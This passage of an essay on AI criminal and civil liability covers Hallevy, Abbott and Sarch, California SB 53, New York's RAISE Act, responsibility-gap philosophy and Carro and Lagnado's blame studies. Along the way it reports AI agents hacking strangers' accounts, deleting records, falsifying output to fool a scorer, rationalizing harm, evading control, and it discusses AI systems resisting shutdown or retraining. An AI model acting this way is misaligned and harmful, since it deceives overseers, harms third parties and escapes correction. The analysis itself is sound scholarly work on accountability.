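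Under *direct liability*, the AI itself is guilty if it meets both elements of the offence. Hallevy defines knowledge as taking in factual information and understanding it, and intent as having an aim and acting to achieve it. These definitions resemble the tests under which Mythos 5 counts as having intended to publish its malicious package and having been reckless about strangers. He would also adapt the penalties, replacing execution with deletion and prison with a period out of service.

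Hallevy seems somewhat uncomfortable with this. In the preface to a later book, Hallevy allows that perhaps nobody should impose criminal liability on machines, "at least yet", but argues that this "odd consequence is inevitable" unless the law's basic definitions change. The Ninth Circuit avoided this result more simply, by reading "whoever" to mean a person.

### Whether punishing an AI would achieve anything

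In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the law professors Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch examine what they call *hard AI crimes*, in which an AI does something that would be criminal if a person did it, but no person is criminally to blame. NALSAR Tech Law Forum gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that started posting racist and sexist messages soon after its 2016 launch. The money-making agent is a better example than Tay, which people deliberately goaded and most of whose posts weren't crimes.

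Abbott and Sarch take the case for punishment seriously. Convicting an AI model would show the victims that society condemns what happened to them. It might also deter carelessness, because developers would risk losing a valuable model.

The obvious objection to punishing an AI is that punishment can't deter it. One model's conviction wouldn't change another model's behavior unless the developer trained that model on the news, and the developer could train it to behave well anyway. A model that did respond to threats might hide evidence to avoid punishment. Agents at OpenAI falsified their output just to fool a scorer.

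The argument about deterring developers is better, but it doesn't require convicting the model. Thousands of copies of a model run at once, and each stops when its job is done, so deleting the copy that broke in achieves almost nothing. Deleting the model itself would punish its developer and all its honest customers. A fine would fall on the developer alone, and a court could set it in proportion to the harm.

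The other main objection to punishing a model is that it has no guilty mind. Companies have no minds either, but courts regularly convict them by attributing a human employee's mental state to the company. In a hard AI crime, no employee has the required mental state. Abbott and Sarch suggest that a court could instead look at how an AI functions, and treat it as culpable if it gathers information, pursues goals and disregards other people's interests.

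In "Punishing Artificial Intelligence: Legal Fiction or Science Fiction", Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch conclude that punishing AI isn't incoherent but that the alternatives are better. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law and wider civil liability, with a designated person answerable for each system. Their proposal seems right, provided the designated person can stop the system. Otherwise companies would have an incentive to appoint somebody junior to take the blame.

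### Statutes that describe a model's conduct as a crime

Legislators have found another use for criminal concepts. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text of a law that describes a model's conduct partly as if a person had done it. The law defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must be doing one of these things:

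- giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", where the conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The weapons clause treats the model as an instrument. It includes a test of uplift, since it excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's. The clause on evading control treats the model as an actor.

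The definition determines what developers have to do, not whether anyone is guilty of a crime. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Developers must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) notes that legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is very little for companies of this size.

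The Hugging Face intrusion probably didn't have to be reported, since nobody died and the losses seem to have been far below $1 billion. The best argument for a duty to report is that a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, but the agents also falsified records. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, which isn't quite the same as a monitor.

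New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally had a broader clause. It covered an AI model's conduct with no meaningful human intervention if the same conduct by a human would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or would be soliciting or aiding such a crime. The conduct had to cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced most of this with definitions close to California's, including the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

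Comparing a model to a human criminal raises the problem of intent again. Killing 60 people by accident isn't murder, and taking property by mistake isn't theft. So a regulator has to decide whether the model's "conduct" includes something like intent. If it does, the regulator needs the kind of evidence that Anthropic gathered by rerunning Mythos 5. If it doesn't, an industrial accident caused by an AI controller could count as murder under the Act. Cyberattacks avoid the problem because California lists them separately from conduct that would be a crime if a human did it.

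The word "meaningful" is even harder to interpret. The clause requires that nobody provided meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision, but it doesn't specify whose supervision counts. A cyberattack may therefore fall outside the clause if the criminal closely supervises his own agent. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign approved each main stage, so a billion-dollar attack run in the same way might not count under any part of the definition, unless the model also evaded control. The same attack would count if the criminal gave one order and then left the model unsupervised. The model is an instrument in both cases, so the clause doesn't really separate instruments from actors.

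A developer could also try to escape the clause by pointing to nominal supervision, such as that of the on-call staff who let OpenAI's test continue in June. Oversight should count as meaningful only if a person understood the step that caused the harm, had time to consider it and could have stopped it. By that standard, the on-call staff's oversight wasn't meaningful if they thought the hacking was a normal part of the test.

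## Deciding whether the model itself can be responsible

When the money-making agent breaks into strangers' accounts, courts look for a person or company to hold responsible. Some philosophers think courts are right to consider only people and companies. Others think that sometimes no person deserves to be held responsible, and a few legal scholars would give the agent duties or rights of its own. All of them can accept that the agent chose the harmful means, but they disagree about whether it could deserve blame for that choice and whether the law should treat it as more than property.

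### Machines as instruments

*Instrumental Robots* (Köhler, 2020) defends the instrument view while accepting that some AI systems are agents in the philosophical sense, because they represent the world, have goals and act on both. Even AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, qualifies, since it tracks the board and makes moves that tend to win. But people have long used agents as instruments. A police dog makes its own decisions, but its trainer has to train it properly and warn buyers of the risks, and its handler has to keep it off bystanders. If it bites one, whoever neglected those duties is responsible.

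Köhler sees no moral difference between using a dog and using a random machine if each has a 5% chance of injuring a bystander. He would hold AI developers to stricter standards than dog breeders, because developers have much more control over what they make. His view is compatible with calling a model an actor, because a handler may still be responsible for a bite even though the dog chose whom to bite.

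Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, reaches a similar conclusion in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006). She argues that computers aren't morally neutral, because designers build their intentions into them. But a computer has no intention to act apart from those of its designers and users, so she assigns moral responsibility to people. In later work she argues that technology doesn't make a gap in responsibility inevitable, though people can create one through bad choices about what to build and who will answer for it.

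Joanna Bryson, who works on AI ethics, objects mainly to *legal personhood*, the status that lets an entity such as a company hold rights and duties, own property, and sue or be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. In *Of, For, and By the People*, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant called a law granting this status "morally unnecessary and legally troublesome". They reviewed earlier legal fictions of personhood that had led to abuse or incoherence, and concluded that the difficulty of holding electronic persons to account outweighs any moral interest the status might protect.

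Pope Leo XIV took the same side on 30 October 2026, when he told AI scientists that "machines are tools, not persons". According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, he warned that personhood would obscure human responsibility and leave victims "to confront a faceless entity". But companies are also fairly faceless, and victims often prefer to sue them because they have money. An electronic person's lack of money or insurance would be a much bigger problem for victims than its facelessness.

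The harder problem for Köhler is that his argument assumes supervision, an idea he takes from Nyholm (2018). *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* describes self-driving cars and military robots as working under people with authority over them. Nyholm calls this a collaboration, while Köhler thinks the machine is only an instrument, but both hold the people responsible. Many agents now run with nobody watching, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face did. Köhler can reply that giving a dangerous job to a machine nobody can predict is reckless in itself. That seems right for a company with OpenAI's resources, but less convincing for a customer who was told the product was safe.

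### The case for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines would cause harms for which it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible. His argument has four main premises:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so its maker can't predict what it will do in a particular situation.
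3. The operator often can't supervise it, because it works too fast or has better information.
4. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same jobs.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer built the lift correctly, but it has since adjusted itself to the building. Because it learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable, even with a better programmer. Matthias thinks the programmer has become a creator of "software organisms" and can't justly take the blame for everything they do.

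*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies similar reasoning to war. Sparrow considers who could be blamed if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed soldiers who were trying to surrender. The programmers set out to build a machine that makes its own choices, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for their adult children's actions. The commanding officer sent the machine but didn't pick its targets. The machine picked them, but it can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow holds that fighting a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each wrongful death, and concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

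Sparrow's conclusion is stronger than Matthias's. Matthias accepts the machines and wants morality and law to adapt to them, while Sparrow treats the responsibility gap as a reason not to deploy them. If Sparrow is right, the gap would make it wrong for a developer to release an unpredictable agent into a dangerous setting, so it couldn't also excuse the developer.

### Testing the premises

The claim about prediction only partly applies to today's language models. A developer normally fixes the model before release, whereas the lift kept learning after it was installed. Agents still pick up information as they work, and the ones that attacked Hugging Face learned a lot from each other's messages. But a developer can run the same model thousands of times beforehand and count how often it misbehaves.

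Matthias dismissed this sort of statistical knowledge because a good average doesn't guarantee against a particular error. That seems too quick. Suppose a tower's lifts make 5,000 journeys a day and strand somebody on one journey in 100,000. The manufacturer can't predict who will get stuck, but it can expect a case about every 20 days, and it can fit a button that summons a lift under manual control. If it chooses not to, it can fairly be held responsible for that choice. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without adequately advertising the dangers.

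Other critics deny that people must have control at the moment of the harm to be responsible for it. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, traces responsibility back to the decision to delegate. In one of her cases, a well-designed robot helps care home residents stand. One man states his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders. Nobody was negligent, but Porter still attributes the harm to everyone who took part in deciding to use the robot, including the designers and the people who approved it.

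She treats blame as a further question. People who delegated are to blame if they were careless, or if the job wasn't valuable enough to justify the risk they imposed on others. Sparing care staff some heavy lifting may well justify the risk, but letting an unsupervised agent loose on the internet to see what happens may not, even if its owner took every precaution customary at the time.

Sometimes harm occurs even though everybody was careful and the job was worth the risk. Köhler calls this an accident and thinks it proper that nobody is responsible. Matthias accepts accidents too, and would blame nobody and let society bear the cost if a technician lost a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. He presumably thinks learning machines are different because they will produce so many such cases. But large numbers of blameless accidents are mainly a reason to compensate victims, which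 insurance or strict liability can do without finding a culprit.

Peter Königs argues that responsibility gaps exist but needn't be a problem. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that nobody who understands the two words can be indifferent to a responsibility gap, just as nobody can describe a calamity that bothers no one. This shows at most that Königs should use another word. The real issue is whether victims lose anything when nobody deserves blame but they are paid in full and the harm is unlikely to recur. Many victims also want an apology or an explanation. A company can give both without having been at fault, though its lawyers may advise against it.

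A more worrying gap arises when the people who understand a system are not the people who expect to answer for it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* describes programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions, and commanders who accept that duty but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen if a developer kept its test results to itself, trusting the vendor to add safeguards, while the vendor trusted the model. These gaps come from how people divide the work, so people can close them.

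In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose closing Sparrow's gap with a "blank check", by which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. This guarantees that somebody will answer for the harm, but it doesn't make that person guilty of an atrocity they couldn't foresee. The arrangement would probably help most by making senior people nervous about accepting that responsibility.

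The Irish Times (2023) reports that Matthias now thinks closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". If he is right, part of the difficulty is that the people who ought to answer for the harm exist but are hard to hold to account.

### Duties without personhood, and rights for safety

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that the law treat AI agents as *legal actors*, which have duties even if they have no rights, and that developers design them to refuse to break important laws. They worry about AI "henchmen" that would obey any order. An official or executive who wants something illegal done currently needs human staff, some of whom will refuse out of conscience or fear of prison. Replacing those staff with obedient agents would remove this check.

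The duty would cover both the ordered break-in and the money-making agent, regardless of who chose the harm. It might also let the logistics firm whose records an agent deleted bring a claim based on vicarious liability. If the agent had a duty not to destroy strangers' property, the deletion would breach it, and a legislature could make the retailer or the vendor pay. Ayres and Balkin get a similar result by judging software against a reasonable human.

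A defender of the instrument view can argue that the agent needs no legal duty of its own, since a statute could order developers to build law-abiding agents. The agent's duty may add only a convenient standard for judging what it did. Such agents are also hard to build, because a model could rationalize breaking a legal duty, much as Mythos 5 explained away the signs that its target was real. Still, a few of the agents that saw the plan to attack Hugging Face refused to join, so it is evidently possible to train models to have some respect for other people's property.

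In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them. Their argument is about human safety and doesn't depend on whether AI has welfare. They argue that if capable systems had goals that conflicted with ours, people would want to shut them down or retrain them, the systems would have an incentive to prevent that, and each side would have a reason to strike first.

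An example with invented payoffs shows how rights are supposed to help. Each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So both attack and get 1. If enforceable contracts let them trade, and trade adds 3 to each side's payoff from mutual peace, each gets 6 when both keep the peace. That is more than the 5 from attacking, so neither side has a reason to attack a peaceful partner.

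Trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Peace also depends on the payoff from attacking staying below 6, and for a system powerful enough to take everything, that payoff might be 50. Property would also give a hostile system resources. The proposal fits future systems with lasting goals much better than current agents, most of which finish a job and stop. For example, it is unclear what use MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software maintainer, would have had for property.

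These proposals are easier to assess separately than as a single yes-or-no question about personhood. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models* discusses the work of the law professor Nadia Batenka, who treats personhood as a bundle of rights on a sliding scale and rejects an "on-off binary switch". Under her approach, a legislature could give an agent one duty and no property rights. Some US states have instead ruled out AI personhood altogether. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* finds that their legislators used genetics as the criterion, which is odd because companies are legal persons and have no genes.

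### Whether responsibility needs consciousness

Much of the dispute over consciousness arises because people use "responsible" in two senses. On one account, which Matthias takes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, responsible people are the proper targets of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. It is hard to see how anyone could rightly resent something with no experiences, any more than they could rightly resent a storm. If blame is resentment, an unconscious model can't deserve it, however well it reasons.

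Some philosophers set a lower standard. Porter denies that today's systems are moral agents, but she thinks a future system might learn to act for other people's sake, and that this would be enough for a "minimal, marginal" share of responsibility. She would look for concern for others in how the system functions. By that test, the OpenAI agent's veto of an email as social engineering was faintly promising. But one veto is very little evidence, and the same model was behind most of the attackers.

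Companies aren't conscious but have had legal duties for centuries, so legal duties don't require consciousness. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) proposed five criteria for a purely legal responsibility of machines and tried to avoid the mind-body problem. Bryson and O'Keefe could therefore agree that models feel nothing and still disagree about the law. Evidence that a model was conscious would matter a great deal for how people should treat it, but it wouldn't show who should pay for the emptied accounts.

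### Whether a sanction can affect a model

Bryson thinks sanctions are the weak point of any scheme to hold AI accountable. In *How do we hold AI itself accountable*, she writes that human justice is "uniquely designed for maintaining societies of organisms like ourselves". People fear losing money, freedom and the good opinion of others, and they carry that fear from one decision to the next. A developer could choose whether to make an AI avoid losses. Punishing a model as a criminal would achieve little for related reasons.

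Salib and Goldstein's proposal offers a gentler sanction, since an agent with property has something to lose. Suppose an agent cares only about its own balance. Breaking the rules pays whenever

$$g > p \times \min(L, W),$$

where $g$ is what the agent gains, $p$ is the chance that a court makes it pay, $L$ is the victim's loss and $W$ is the agent's wealth. If the agent has $10,000, the victim loses $1 million and the chance of paying is 50%, the threat deters only misconduct worth less than $5,000. The victim recovers 1% of the loss at best.

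Lawyers know this problem from companies with too little capital. A legislature could require agents to carry insurance, or make the developer guarantee their debts. Either would protect the victim, and a careful insurer would charge more for a badly behaved model. But the pressure would again fall on a person or company, the one paying the premium. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid the problem by relying more on design than on threats, since a developer can retrain a model that breaks its duties whether or not the model minds.

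### Whether blaming the model lets people off

Instrument theorists fear that people who blame a machine will blame its makers less. *Beyond Personhood* (2025) reports the same fear about limited legal standing for AI, which critics say could shield people from blame as corporate personhood once did. The fear is partly about psychology, and Carro and Lagnado tested it in five online studies with British and American participants (*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, 2026).

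Their story is nearly the same as that of the money-making agent. A user called Henry Brown asks a popular AI to "generate money quickly", and it hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 for how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without that party. The scales were separate, so participants could rate the AI higher without rating Brown lower.

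In the original story, 50 participants rated the AI 80.4 for causality and Brown 42.2. In the next study, Carro and Lagnado gave about 160 people one of three versions of the story. In the first, Brown ordered the hacking. In the second, the AI chose hacking as a way to make money. In the third, the AI also chose the goal, after Brown mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign. A later study added a developer. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking, the developer had found in testing that the AI could plan attacks on banks and released it anyway. In the version where the AI chose the hacking, the developer had skipped proper testing.

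| Version of the story | Causality: user | Causality: AI | Causality: developer | Blame: user | Blame: AI | Blame: developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User ordered the hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 | – | 86.7 | 47.4 | – |
| AI chose the hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 | – | 49.7 | 73.7 | – |
| AI chose the goal and the hacking | 48.0 | 78.1 | – | 49.4 | 73.2 | – |
| User ordered it; developer added | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
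| AI chose it; developer added | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

Ordinary people roughly distinguish between AI as an instrument and AI as an actor. Participants rated Brown as more responsible when he ordered the hacking, even though the AI carried it out, and rated the AI as more responsible when it chose to hack. The ratings barely changed when the AI chose the goal as well. When participants explained their first ratings, they most often mentioned intention and foresight (26% of responses), followed by autonomy (20%) and broken norms (18%).

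Participants didn't treat people and machines alike, however. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI ordered the hacking and Brown carried it out, participants rated Brown at about 84 for causality and the AI at 56. They therefore saw the human as more of a cause whether he gave the order or followed it. When the AI asked only for money and Brown decided to hack the bank, he was rated at about 93, compared with 79.5 for an AI that had made the same decision. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants thought the AI had less freedom to refuse.

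When the AI had chosen the hacking, adding the developer lowered Brown's causality rating from 50.9 to 38.1 and his blame rating from 49.7 to 36.4, even though the new story also had Brown go grocery shopping and leave the AI unsupervised. When Brown had ordered the crime, neither rating fell significantly. The AI's ratings didn't change significantly in either case. Adding a second human culprit apparently reduces the blame on the first but not on the AI.

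These results give mixed support to the fear that blaming the machine excuses people. The developer scored about 80 whether or not the AI had made the harmful choice, so the AI's autonomy didn't excuse the company. The comparison isn't perfect, because the developer's fault also differed between the two stories. Brown benefited when the AI made the choice, but he had also done much less wrong. A proper test would keep everybody's conduct the same and vary only whether the story described the AI as a tool or as a decision-maker. Carro and Lagnado cite an earlier study by Minjoo Joo whose result is closer to what Bryson and the Pope fear. It found that people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable.

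### Why the ratings don't settle who ought to answer

Carro and Lagnado say that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants still held people responsible. But Matthias feared that people would blame somebody who couldn't have controlled the machine, not that they would stop blaming each other. The ratings are some evidence that they might blame such a person. In the version where the AI chose everything, participants gave Brown 49 out of 100 for blame, even though he had only talked about his campaign plans.

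The ratings also change for reasons that should make no moral difference. In the last study, Carro and Lagnado described the same AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the scenario where the AI chose the hacking, this description lowered Brown's causality rating from 50.9 to 25.0 and his blame rating from 49.7 to 28.2, although he had done the same thing. If juries think this way, a defence lawyer could help a client by describing the AI as several parts.

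Some of these gaps may be smaller than they look. The comparisons with and without a developer, or with one part and two, are between studies with different participants, who averaged about 38 years old in the earlier study and 45 or 46 in the later ones. The evidence that the developer's presence helped Brown is also fairly weak, with p-values around 0.04. The stories present as fact what the AI decided and what the developer failed to do, but a court would spend most of its time trying to establish those facts.

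The ratings help predict how jurors will react before a judge instructs them, and where the instructions will most need to correct those reactions. They can't show whether Brown had a duty to supervise the AI or who could have prevented the next hack most cheaply, and even a large majority can be unfair to the person nearest the accident.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes a recurring pattern in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system's failure. She calls this operator a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the technology and its makers. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, much of the blame fell on operators whose control panel had misled them about whether a valve was closed. After Air France flight 447 crashed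 in 2009, killing 228 people, much of the blame fell on the pilots. They had made serious mistakes, but only after iced-up sensors made the autopilot disconnect, leaving them in a situation for which years of automated flying had prepared them badly.

Vasquez, the safety driver in the Uber crash, fits the pattern, since prosecutors charged her and not the company. Elish's account seems to conflict with the experiment, in which participants blamed the distant developer more than the user who went shopping. This is probably because Carro and Lagnado told participants what the developer had done wrong. After a real accident, the operator's mistake is usually obvious within days, while the company decisions that led to it may not become public for years.

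The on-call staff at OpenAI who let the hacking test continue in June 2026 are in an awkward position for the same reason. The public knows about their advice but knows much less about who decided to run the test without chain-of-thought monitors or to give agents tasks they couldn't solve.
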